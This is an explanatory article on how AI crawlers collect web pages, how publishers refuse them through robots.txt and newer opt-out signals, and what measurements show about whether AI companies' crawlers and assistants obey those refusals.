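# Web publishers' resistance to AI scraping, and whether it checks AI developers

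## How AI developers collect web pages, and why publishers object

AI developers train language and image models on very large collections of text and pictures, mostly from the open web. They gather this material with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, mostly without asking or paying the people who published it. Many of these publishers, who include news groups, forums, code hosts and individual artists, object. Some use robots.txt, a public text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages of a site, to refuse crawlers, though a crawler's operator can ignore it. Others block crawlers at the server, trap them in endless generated pages, alter images to mislead models, charge for access or withhold licences. The dispute began over copying and lost income, but it also raises the question of whether publishers hold a governance lever, a way for outsiders to change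 what AI developers do in a direction the outsiders choose.

### What happens when a crawler visits

A crawler works through a queue of web addresses, requesting each page from the server that holds it, much as a browser does. Each request includes a user agent name, such as "GPTBot", that identifies the program, and comes from an IP address, a number that identifies the machine or network that sent it. The server may return the page, refuse with the status code 403 ("forbidden"), or respond with 429 ("too many requests"), a signal to slow down. If the server returns a page, the crawler stores a copy and adds any new links to its queue. A crawler can reach billions of pages this way from a short list of starting addresses.

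The user agent name proves little, because any program can send any name. An IP address is harder to fake, because the server's reply has to reach it. Large operators publish the address ranges their crawlers use, so a site owner who finds "GPTBot" in the server's log can check the address against OpenAI's range. *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) identifies this check as the step people most often skip. Public statistics have a related weakness. Many come from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) counted AI crawlers by matching the names in requests against a list, which misses any scraper posing as an ordinary browser.

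Crawlers also differ in what their operators do with the pages, and OpenAI runs a separate program for each of three uses. GPTBot, a training crawler, collects pages that OpenAI may use to train new models. OAI-SearchBot, a search crawler, builds the index from which ChatGPT draws its search results. ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher, loads a page immediately to answer a question somebody has asked ChatGPT. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

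Google's Googlebot is a mixed-use crawler, which collects pages for both the search index and AI training. A publisher that blocks it disappears from Google's search results, whereas a publisher can block OpenAI's GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's. Google-Extended is a partial remedy. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) describes it as a name that publishers can put in robots.txt to keep their pages from training Gemini, Google's family of models. However, Googlebot still collects the pages, and the publisher has to trust Google about how it uses them.

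Elbeyoglu reads Cloudflare's data as showing that training crawlers made 44.0 percent of AI-bot requests in September 2026, mixed-use crawlers 40.5 percent, search crawlers 10.6 percent and user-triggered fetchers 3.1 percent. The search share was 2.6 percent in January. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) attributes nearly 80 percent of AI crawling in July 2025 to training. That count had no mixed-use category, so the two figures do not show that training's share fell.

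### Common Crawl

AI developers can also train models on pages from sites they have never crawled. They usually get these pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes the results as free archives, each with billions of pages. Developers download the archives, remove duplicates and junk, then train on the rest. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that filtered Common Crawl text supplied 60 percent of the training mix. LAION, a German non-profit, extracted image links and captions from Common Crawl's archives, and Stability AI used the resulting dataset to train its image generator Stable Diffusion.

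In such a case, the publisher's server log shows only occasional visits from CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. In July 2025 CCBot made 0.1 percent of the AI-only crawling that Cloudflare recorded, against 28.1 percent for GPTBot. Traffic is a poor guide to which crawler is worth refusing, because one copy in a public archive can serve any number of developers, and it stays there even if the publisher later changes robots.txt.

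### Pages in exchange for visitors

Publishers put up with crawlers for decades because search engines sent them readers. According to Belson and Rhea's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, search engines showed little more than a title, so readers had to click through for the rest, and the site earned money from the visit. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that ten years earlier Google had crawled two pages for every visitor it sent, according to Axios, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Cloudflare CEO Confirms the Obvious*.

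AI weakens this exchange in two ways. Training crawls send publishers no visitors, as AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) points out, because the content goes into the model without a link back to the source. When an assistant answers from a page it has just read, the reader often has no reason to open the page.

Cloudflare measures the balance with a crawl-to-referral ratio. It divides the number of HTML pages that a company's crawlers and fetchers request by the number of HTML page requests that come from links on the company's own service. The server recognises the latter by the Referer header, in which the browser names the site where the reader clicked. Suppose that in one month GPTBot requests 9,000 pages of a site, OAI-SearchBot 2,500 and ChatGPT-User 500, and that eight readers click through from ChatGPT's website. The ratio is 12,000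 to 8, or 1,500 to one. If four more readers came from ChatGPT's phone app and the app sent no Referer header, the true ratio would be 1,000 to one, but the measured ratio would still be 1,500 to one. Belson and Rhea believe that native apps generally omit the header, and say that their ratios may be too high by an unknown amount.

One widely repeated figure for OpenAI's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent is wrong. The Kashmir Monitor's *Cloudflare unveils marketplace allowing websites to charge AI bots for content scraping* put the ratio for June 2025 at 17,000 to one. The Cloudflare (2025) post that announced the figure gave 1,700 to one, and the company's later monthly table gives 1,655.9. The ratios in the table below come from that monthly table for 2025 and from Elbeyoglu, who drew them from Cloudflare's public data, for 2026.

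| Company | January 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 71,283 | 47,779 | 549 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,656 | 1,309 | 341 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 201 | 112 | 2,373 |
| Microsoft | 39 | 42 | 36 | 40 |
| Google | 3.8 | 13.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Anthropic's early figures made many headlines, but they deserve the least weight. Belson attributes their size and large swings to Claude sending so few readers to other sites that a handful more or fewer changed the ratio by tens of thousands. The ratio has fallen steeply since Claude gained web search with clickable sources in the spring of 2025. The ratio for Perplexity, an AI search company, has risen, and it passed Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. Elbeyoglu's firm, SEOmator, which sells website analytics, found ratios of the same order on the sites it monitors in July 2026, with 2,363 for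 Anthropic and 179 for OpenAI.

Even after these changes, OpenAI took about seventy times as many pages as Google did in September 2026 for each visitor it sent to websites. These figures are averages across sites, and the companies' ratios were much closer together when Cloudflare looked at news and publishing sites alone in August 2025. The ratio also stays level when crawling and visits fall at the same rate, so a publisher can lose readers without any change in it. Google's ratio barely moved between January and September 2026, but a newspaper cannot tell from that whether it has kept its readers from Google.

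### Did bots overtake people in 2026?

On 3 June 2026 Prince announced that automated requests for web content had passed human ones on Cloudflare's network, by 57.4 percent to 42.6 percent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, this happened in May, and in November 2025 the company had still expected it in the second half of 2027. Press reports took this to mean that AI agents now outnumber people online, as in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). But the same article says that ordinary bots overtook people more than a decade ago and that Prince called the data "a bit messy".

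Cloudflare's earlier numbers give more reason for doubt. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives the company's averages for HTML requests in 2025: 43.5 percent came from people, 47.9 percent from non-AI bots, 4.5 percent from Googlebot and 4.2 percent from AI bots. Bots already made about 57 percent of requests, and AI bots accounted for a small part of that. Unless Cloudflare counted differently in 2026, the crossing was not the first. The result also depends on which requests are counted, because a person's browser loads images, scripts and style files along with each page, while a crawler mostly fetches the text. Across all types of content, bots made 35.5 percent of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 percent a year earlier, according to the analysis of Cloudflare's data in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Automated traffic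 is growing, but people still make most requests.

### What publishers object to

Publishers that depend on advertising or subscriptions complain of losing visitors. "Bots don't click on ads," Prince told an interviewer. Among Cloudflare's news customers, visits from Google were 15 percent lower in April 2025 than in January, soon after Google extended AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, to more countries. Cloudflare shows that the two events coincided but did not test for other causes. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that human traffic fell by as much as 40 percent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. Both figures come from Cloudflare, which sells blocking tools, and the second describes the worst cases without giving an average.

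Publishers also object that AI companies sell products built partly from their work without giving them a share of the revenue. A publisher can have this complaint even if it has lost no readers. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but crawlers visit millions of sites, so almost all publishers have no agreement.

Server load is hardest on sites that never tried to make money from their readers. AI World cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia: bandwidth for multimedia files had risen 50 percent since January 2024, and bots caused roughly 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. Crawlers cost more to serve per page than people do because people mostly request the same popular pages, which a nearby cache can return cheaply, while crawlers also request obscure pages stored only on the central servers. More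 than half of AI crawling is wasted on pages that have not changed, according to Softprom's *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet*, a vendor's page.

Artists also object that image models can imitate their style. A model trained on an illustrator's work can produce new pictures in the same style on request, and copyright generally protects particular works but not style. Buyers who once commissioned the illustrator may settle for the imitation.

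These grievances call for different remedies. A fee would address the complaint about unpaid use, and slower crawling would lower hosting bills. Neither would bring readers back to a news site or stop a model from imitating a particular artist's style.

### Dates

- 1994: Martijn Koster proposes robots.txt.
- 2007: Common Crawl begins.
- September 2022: The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes robots.txt as a formal standard.
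- January 2023: Three artists sue Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt.
- August 2023: OpenAI names GPTBot and explains how to refuse it.
- September 2023: Google introduces Google-Extended.
- December 2023: The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft.
- July 2024: Cloudflare offers its customers a one-click block on AI crawlers.
- July 2025: Cloudflare starts to block training crawlers by default on new sites and tests charges per page.
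- September 2025: Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sues Google over AI summaries.
- June 2026: Cloudflare announces that bots have passed people in requests for web content.
- 15 September 2026: Cloudflare's new defaults turn away mixed-use crawlers on pages with advertisements.

### Four tests of resistance

The effect of publishers' resistance should be measured by how much usable text or imagery is missing from training sets, and by whether the models are worse as a result. Counting refusals is not enough, because developers may still get a refused page through an archive, a licensed copy or a crawler under another name.

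Publishers can raise AI developers' costs by charging licence fees. Blocks and traps may also raise costs by wasting machine time and engineers' effort, but this will affect a developer's decisions only if the added cost is large compared with what the developer already spends on a model.

It is hard to tell whether publishers' resistance changes developers' conduct, because a change that looks like a concession may be something the company wanted for its own reasons. For example, OpenAI now runs separate crawlers for training and search, so publishers can block one and allow the other, a choice Google does not offer.

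A publisher that blocks a crawler can offer its pages again in return for money or for crawling that puts less load on its servers. For blocking to work as a governance lever, publishers would also have to be able to set other conditions, for instance on how a developer tests its models or what it lets them be used for, and the developer would have to want the pages enough to accept.

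## Writing a refusal that crawlers can read

The easiest way to refuse AI training is to add a few lines to robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, devised the file in 1994 when crawlers were overwhelming his site, as Google's Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines followed it informally for more than twenty years before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, *RFC 9309*, in 2022. In it, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". Crawlers vary in how far they comply.

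### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler looks for the file at a fixed address, /robots.txt at the top of the site. The file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, which give the beginning of a path. This sample refuses training but permits search:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
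User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Suppose GPTBot is about to fetch /news/flood.html. It searches the file for its own name, ignoring capitals, and finds the group at the top. "Disallow: /" matches because every path begins with a slash, so GPTBot should not fetch the page. For /press/logo.html, both rules match, and the longer one applies regardless of the order in which they are listed. "/press/" has seven characters and "/" has one, so GPTBot may fetch the logo. If matching Allow and Disallow rules are the same length, the Allow rule applies.

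The file doesn't name OAI-SearchBot, so that crawler follows the "*" group, which applies to every crawler without a group of its own. It may fetch anything except the drafts, and so may Googlebot. But a crawler that has its own group ignores the "*" group. If the publisher later adds a group for OAI-SearchBot containing only "Allow: /", that crawler may fetch the drafts as well.

Changes to robots.txt can take a day to work, because crawlers may keep a copy of the file for up to 24 hours. Errors matter more, because a crawler may treat the site as having no rules if the server answers its request for robots.txt with an error in the 400s. A firewall that returns 403 to every request from a crawler, including the one for robots.txt, therefore hides the written refusal and leaves the crawler free, under the standard, to try every page. If the error is in the 500s, the crawler must stay away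 from the whole site, although after a long outage, for example 30 days, it may act as if there were no file. Koster and colleagues also warn that a Disallow line makes the path it lists public.

### Names for crawlers and names for uses

| Name | Operator | What a refusal covers | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | New copies in the archives that many developers train on | 2012 or earlier |
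| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collection for training | August 2023 |
| Google-Extended | Google | Training Gemini on pages that Googlebot collects | September 2023 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Collection for training | Spring 2024 or earlier |
| Applebot-Extended | Apple | Training Apple's models on pages that Applebot collects | June 2024 |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Appearing in ChatGPT's search results | July 2024 |

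Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended are instructions about how Google and Apple may use the pages that Googlebot and Applebot collect. They aren't crawlers, and no program sends either name with a request, so neither name appears in server logs and a firewall rule against them has no effect.

### Signals that do not depend on a crawler's name

Several newer opt-out signals apply to a use of the content, no matter which crawler fetches it. The art site DeviantArt introduced the "noai" and "noimageai" tags in November 2022. The tags go in a page's HTML or in the header a server sends with a file, so an artist can opt out a single picture. No standards body has defined them, and they work only if developers choose to look for them.

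A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium published the TDM Reservation Protocol in 2022 in response to European copyright law. A 2019 EU directive permits text and data mining (TDM) of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, and reservations for online works should be machine-readable. To reserve the right under the protocol, a site sets "tdm-reservation" to 1, and it can also link to its licensing terms.

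In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which publishers express by adding a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. Another signal, "ai-input", covers feeding a page to a model while it answers a question, which older training opt-outs mostly don't cover. The line does not change which paths a crawler may fetch. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF that October, proposes a version limited to search and training.

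### The IETF's attempt at a common vocabulary

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, in early 2025 to replace this assortment with one set of terms. One of the group's two drafts defines the uses that a publisher can allow or refuse. The other, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), covers where to write the choice. An earlier version, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), gives the example "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", which can go into robots.txt or into the header of a single page. A use that the publisher does not mention counts as "unknown", and if two statements conflict, the refusal prevails.

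Neither draft is finished, and both of the group's deadlines have passed. The first was August 2025 and the second August 2026, according to the group's history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. An AI-generated summary of the November 2025 meeting, the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), describes the group as "back to square one" after its drafts failed the last round of comments. By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms, and the official minutes from the IETF (2026) record that the group made progress at meetings but little between them. As of August 2026, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reported no known deployment beyond the drafters' own demonstrations.

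Members disagree about what counts as training. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that a poll of the room favoured a definition covering AI models in general. Some participants feared that a narrower definition would let a developer train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. Others worried that a broad one would cover spam filters and software that detects child abuse images. The newest vocabulary draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), from September, defines training narrowly. It counts only the training of generative models and leaves out models used only to classify, rank or score.

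Search has been harder to define, because search engines also train models to rank pages. The September draft counts a service as search if it links to the original and shows excerpts only to help people judge a result's relevance. Summaries do not qualify. A publisher that allows search also allows training of models that serve only that search service, even if it has refused AI training in general. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the March meeting, records a worry that a search engine could use its bargaining power to index only publishers that consent to training.

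Participants disagree most about pages that a model reads to answer someone's question. Publishers' representatives argued in April that this kind of crawling is replacing search traffic and that publishers need a way to refuse it. Another participant objected that controlling what people do with published information goes against the bargain on which the open web rests. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European policy group, co-edits the vocabulary. Open Future (2026) called two positions in the 2025 version of this dispute "irreconcilable". Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft had categories only for training and search, but in September they restored one for "AI use". They still mark the whole text as lacking consensus, and they have not settled whether a user who gives an assistant a link has "directly" provided the page.

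The group also tried a catch-all category for automated processing but dropped it in November 2025. Supporters said a site owner cannot list every future use. Opponents pointed out that such a broad refusal could also apply to screen readers and captioning tools.

### One line for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler scheme from outside the group's two drafts. Anthropic's Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes an ordinary robots.txt group that names a use where a crawler's name would normally stand:

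```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The name is spelled oddly because RFC 9309 allows only letters, hyphens and underscores in a name, and following that rule lets software that already reads robots.txt read this one. A publisher who adds the two lines refuses AI training by every company that supports the scheme, without having to keep a list of their crawlers.

When Rijo (2026) compared the announcements in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, no company had started to honour the line. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, while OpenAI promised to do so "in the coming months" and Anthropic gave no date. The effect will also differ between companies. At Google, the line will keep pages out of both training and Gemini answers that draw on web pages. Sites that have relied on Microsoft's older tags, NoArchive and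 NoCache, to refuse AI use will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. OpenAI calls the scheme voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and says that its existing crawler controls will continue. Publishers therefore still need to name individual crawlers.

The proposal has no standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft and more than a thousand arrive each year. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway because the companies behind it are so large. She also notes that the scheme has no matching line for sites that want to allow search but refuse training, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and the AIPREF drafts already had a definition of search that it could have used.

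### How many sites refuse

Published counts of refusals run from about 3 percent of sites to 64 percent, mainly because they describe different sites. All three counts below come from commercial vendors. *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026), by TechnologyChecker, which sells website data, follows Cloudflare's sample of leading domains over a year. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by Andrews, reports a survey of popular sites by Zyte, which sells scraping tools. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), by Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, whose company measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, uses a random sample of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator.

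| Count | Sample | Date | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechnologyChecker | 3,792 robots.txt files of top domains | September 2025 | Refuse GPTBot on the whole site | 7.2% |
| TechnologyChecker | 4,320 robots.txt files of top domains | August 2026 | Refuse GPTBot on the whole site | 12.2% |
| Andrews | 11,100 top sites | 2026 | Name an AI crawler in order to refuse it | 12.7% |
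| Andrews | Newspapers among those sites | 2026 | Name an AI crawler in order to refuse it | 64% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-up sites | October 2026 | Refuse at least one training crawler | 3.2% |

Newspapers sell their text, whereas a young software company publishes pages to help customers find it. The denominators also differ, because TechnologyChecker divides by the number of robots.txt files, while Mehri and colleagues include 73 sites without one and count them as open to everyone.

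Andrews gets the "four in 10" in his title by adding another 27.2 percent of sites, whose "*" group disallows everything. Such a rule also disallows Googlebot unless the file names it separately, and Andrews concedes that some of these rules may predate the AI dispute. Mehri and colleagues found no site that shut out all crawlers in this way. The 12.7 percent is the better measure of deliberate refusal. In a separate Cloudflare scan, 79.3 percent of 108,684 domains passed a check for "AI rules" in robots.txt, but a site can evidently pass that check with much less than a refusal.

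TechnologyChecker's figure for refusals of GPTBot fell to 8.1 percent in late September 2026. Refusals of every training crawler dropped in the same week, while the number of robots.txt files that allowed GPTBot stayed level. This suggests that the fall came from a change in Cloudflare's sample rather than in publishers' decisions.

Over the year before that, refusals and explicit permissions both grew. In September 2025, 1.77 files refused OAI-SearchBot for each one that allowed it. By August 2026 the ratio was 0.94, so slightly more files allowed the search crawler than refused it. For GPTBot the ratio fell from 3.72 to 2.33. Andrews finds the same order in his larger sample, with five refusals per permission for GPTBot and two for OAI-SearchBot. These totals do not show that the same sites refuse training and allow search, but Mehri and colleagues checked file by file. Of the 18 start-ups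 that refused a training crawler, 15 refused none of the three main AI search crawlers.

### Where a correct file fails

In the sample file above, a new company's training crawler would fall into the "*" group and could take everything but the drafts. The publisher could instead refuse everyone under "*" and name only the crawlers it wants to allow. That would also shut out web archives, researchers and any new search engine until the publisher heard of them and added their names.

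Crawlers' names also change. Anthropic once used "anthropic-ai", and a file that lists only that name does not refuse ClaudeBot. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's solution, Bot Preference Sync. The site owner picks a category, such as training, and Cloudflare writes the crawlers' names into robots.txt and keeps the list up to date. The service is free, but the owner has to accept Cloudflare's classification of crawlers. An owner who wants an exception for an AI company they have a deal with must switch the service off and edit the file by hand.

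Even a complete list in robots.txt covers only one host, so a blog on a subdomain needs its own file. If a newspaper's article also runs on a partner's site, or a reader pastes it into a forum, the other site's robots.txt applies to that copy. A refusal also has no effect on copies that developers or Common Crawl already hold.

Many creators, such as illustrators with portfolios on hosting platforms and writers on social networks, cannot edit the robots.txt file that covers their work. The platform's operator controls it, and may prefer to license its users' work to AI companies. Keller and Thomson caution that a developer reading robots.txt can tell only that a preference came from the server, not whether the author or the operator chose it.

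## Testing whether crawlers obey

A site owner can test whether a crawler obeys robots.txt by changing the file and watching the server log. The results can be misleading because requests may stop for reasons unrelated to the file, and an AI company may get a page without sending any request under its own name.

### How to run a test

To test a training crawler such as GPTBot, a site owner picks two similar sets of pages and logs every request for them and for robots.txt for several weeks. The owner then disallows the crawler from one set in robots.txt and leaves the other open. The owner ignores the first day after the change, because the crawler may still be using an old copy of the file, and discards any request from outside OpenAI's published IP ranges.

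The test includes open pages for comparison because training crawlers work in bursts. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, describes weeks of intense crawling followed by relative quiet in the second-quarter edition of its *State of the Bots* (2025). Suppose GPTBot's requests for the refused pages fell from 900 in the month before the change to 90 in the month after. If its requests for the open pages fell from 800 to 80 over the same period, the drop probably came from GPTBot finishing a round of collecting, not from partial obedience to the refusal.

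An AI assistant is easier to test, because the owner can prompt the visit. The owner creates a page that nothing links to, at an address nobody could guess, and puts a unique string on it, such as an invented reference number. The owner then disallows the page's whole folder in robots.txt, because listing the page itself would reveal its address. Finally, the owner pastes the address into the assistant and asks for the number. A correct answer proves that the assistant obtained the page, whatever user agent name the request used.

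Stored copies can spoil this test. TollBit put up pages with a code that changed every second, so each answer showed when the assistant had fetched the page. In 2025 ChatGPT repeated the same code for about 30 minutes, even to different users. Gemini did so for about 15 minutes, separately for each user, and Claude was still giving its first code after 16 days. If an owner adds a refusal to an existing page, the assistant may still answer correctly from a copy it made before the refusal. Using a new page with a new string avoids this problem.

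### An experiment with stricter and stricter files

In 2025, academic researchers tested how bots responded to successive versions of robots.txt. They followed 130 bots that identified themselves by name, using 40 days of logs from 36 websites. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones.

Part of this may be accidental. A bot that would have visited only the permitted pages anyway will comply with a mild rule even if it never checks the rule, but a bot can comply with a total refusal only by staying off the site. The result is still bad for publishers who object to AI training, because most of them write total refusals.

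The researchers also found that some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely requested robots.txt at all. The IETF's working group is trying to agree on clearer wording for the file, but this cannot influence a crawler that never requests it. Companies differ within that category, however. TollBit saw OpenAI's search crawler request robots.txt several times during its 2025 tests, and Claude-User check the file before fetching a page.

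### Planted pages

In August 2025 Cloudflare investigated Perplexity after customers complained that Perplexity's assistant could still read sites that had blocked it. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, refused all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots at the server. Perplexity still answered questions with details from pages on those domains. Cloudflare traced this to requests disguised as Chrome on a Mac, which came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated that Perplexity sent 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under the name Perplexity-User.

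Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase and suggested that Cloudflare wanted publicity. The reply is a reasonable challenge to the estimate of millions of requests, because Cloudflare had to infer from technical traces who sent them. It is a weak answer to the planted pages, because Perplexity used their text even if BrowserBase fetched them.

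Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped crawling. When Cloudflare removed the refusal from that file and served a block page instead, the crawler stopped again, and no disguised requests followed.

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* extended the method to twelve assistants in July 2026. The testers pasted two secret addresses into each assistant by hand, one that robots.txt allowed and one that it disallowed. They asked for a summary of each page and the unique reference number on it, then compared the answers with the server log. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page. Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi fetched it.

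Of those nine, only Mistral's assistant clearly identified its fetcher. Copilot's request came through Diffbot, a scraping company, and looked like it came from an ordinary browser. A single prompt to Grok produced requests from 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, each falsely labeled as coming from a browser on a Mac. The testers could attribute these requests to Grok only because they had given the web address in the prompt to no one else.

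The secret addresses make the method convincing, but the test covered only one site and one round of prompts, so the result may not reflect how a fetcher usually behaves. The article also contradicts itself slightly. It says that every fetched page's number appeared in the answer, but also that Perplexity answered that it could not open a page which, according to the log, it had fetched. In such cases the log is better evidence than the answer.

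Perplexity's good result in Search Engine World's 2026 test is compatible with Cloudflare's finding a year earlier. Cloudflare saw the disguised requests when it blocked Perplexity's declared bots at the server, whereas Search Engine World relied on robots.txt alone.

### TollBit's count of bypasses

TollBit continuously measures crawler behaviour on its customers' sites. Its *State of the Bots* (2026), subtitled "The Bad Bots", covers the first half of the year. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that the sample had 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit records a bypass whenever an AI bot requests a page that robots.txt bars it from, even if the bot's operator has never promised to obey the file, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

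The table combines that coverage with earlier editions of TollBit's *State of the Bots*, including the first-quarter edition (2025), and with Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which gives the figures for late 2025.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| March 2025 | Number of scrapes that bypassed robots.txt | More than 26 million |
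| April to June 2025 | Share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| October to December 2025 | Share of AI bot scrapes that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
| October to December 2025 | The same share for ChatGPT-User alone | 42% |
| January to June 2026 | Share of identified page fetchers that reached refused pages on European sites | About 15% |

The 15 percent for 2026 covers only European sites and user-triggered fetchers, and Search Engine Journal reports it as a share of fetchers rather than of requests, so it does not mean that bots have become more obedient.

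The rise from 3.3 to 30 percent is also hard to interpret, because the rate depends on publishers as well as bots. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and fetches 1,000 pages every quarter. Its bypass rate is 5 percent if publishers refuse it on 50 of those pages, and 30 percent if they later refuse it on 300, even though the bot behaves the same way. TollBit saw refusals grow over this period. The mix of bots changed too, with training crawls falling by around 15 percent and fetches to answer users' questions rising by around 33 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Several companies say that robots.txt does not bind those fetches, so the overall rate would have risen even if every bot had behaved as before.

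Bypassing in the 2026 data is better measured as a share of the sites that refused a given bot. By that measure, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached refused pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them. A site counts after a single request, so the figure shows how widespread bypassing is but not how often it happens.

ChatGPT-User reached pages it had been refused on more sites than any other fetcher, but more sites had refused it. Only 9 percent of European sites refuse Claude-User and 13 percent refuse Perplexity-User, compared with 26 percent of North American sites for each. PPC Land points out that a bot can break a refusal only on a site that has refused it, so a low count may only mean that publishers haven't heard of the bot.

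TollBit also found that bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of North American sites. The difference may come from which publishers use TollBit. In early 2026, its median European site received four times as many AI scrapes as its median North American site, but a year earlier its European sites had averaged 27 percent fewer AI requests than American ones. Digiday reports that neither Cloudflare nor the bot-blocking company DataDome sees the same regional gap in scraping.

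TollBit, Cloudflare and DataDome all sell protection against bots, so alarming numbers help their business. Their server logs are still worth considering, but the figures depend on how each company counts. TollBit, for instance, counts a bypass the same way whether or not the company responsible had promised to obey publishers' instructions.

### Does robots.txt cover a page that a user asked for?

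Operators of user-triggered fetchers disagree about whether they should obey robots.txt.

| Fetcher | What the operator says about robots.txt | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity-User | It generally ignores the file | Perplexity defended this position in August 2025 |
| ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" | OpenAI changed its wording on 9 December 2025 |
| Claude-User | It respects the file, as do Anthropic's two other bots | Anthropic clarified this on 25 February 2026 |
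| Google-Agent | It generally ignores the file | Google listed the fetcher on 20 March 2026 |

OpenAI's documentation used to present robots.txt as a control for all three of its main bots, but the new version mentions only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. The marketing consultant Pieter Serraris spotted the change, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI says it left out the third bot because users initiate that bot's visits.

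Google had a category for such fetchers before Google-Agent existed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Google Crawlers & Fetchers Docs With Affects & Snippets* (2024) shows the category in Google's documentation that September. It also includes older tools such as Google Site Verifier, which loads a page when somebody asks Google to check it. Google says that Googlebot, by contrast, always obeys robots.txt on its automatic crawls.

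Perplexity argues that its assistant works for the reader, much as a browser does, so a person who may open a page should be free to send a program to read it. Information Age's *Perplexity accused of stealth crawling websites* quotes the company as saying that a rule against such programs would "criminalise email clients and web browsers". The argument has some force, and at the IETF, opponents of a catch-all refusal had a similar worry about screen readers.

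But AI assistants differ from browsers in several ways. People who ask ChatGPT a question often don't name a page, so the assistant chooses which pages to open and may open several. A browser also brings the publisher a reader, whereas TollBit found that AI applications made 135 real-time scrapes for each visitor they sent in the second quarter of 2025. A single fetch may also serve more than one person, since ChatGPT and Claude gave stored copies to other users in TollBit's caching tests. A publisher could accept an assistant reading a page for one user and still object to a company keeping the text to answer other people.

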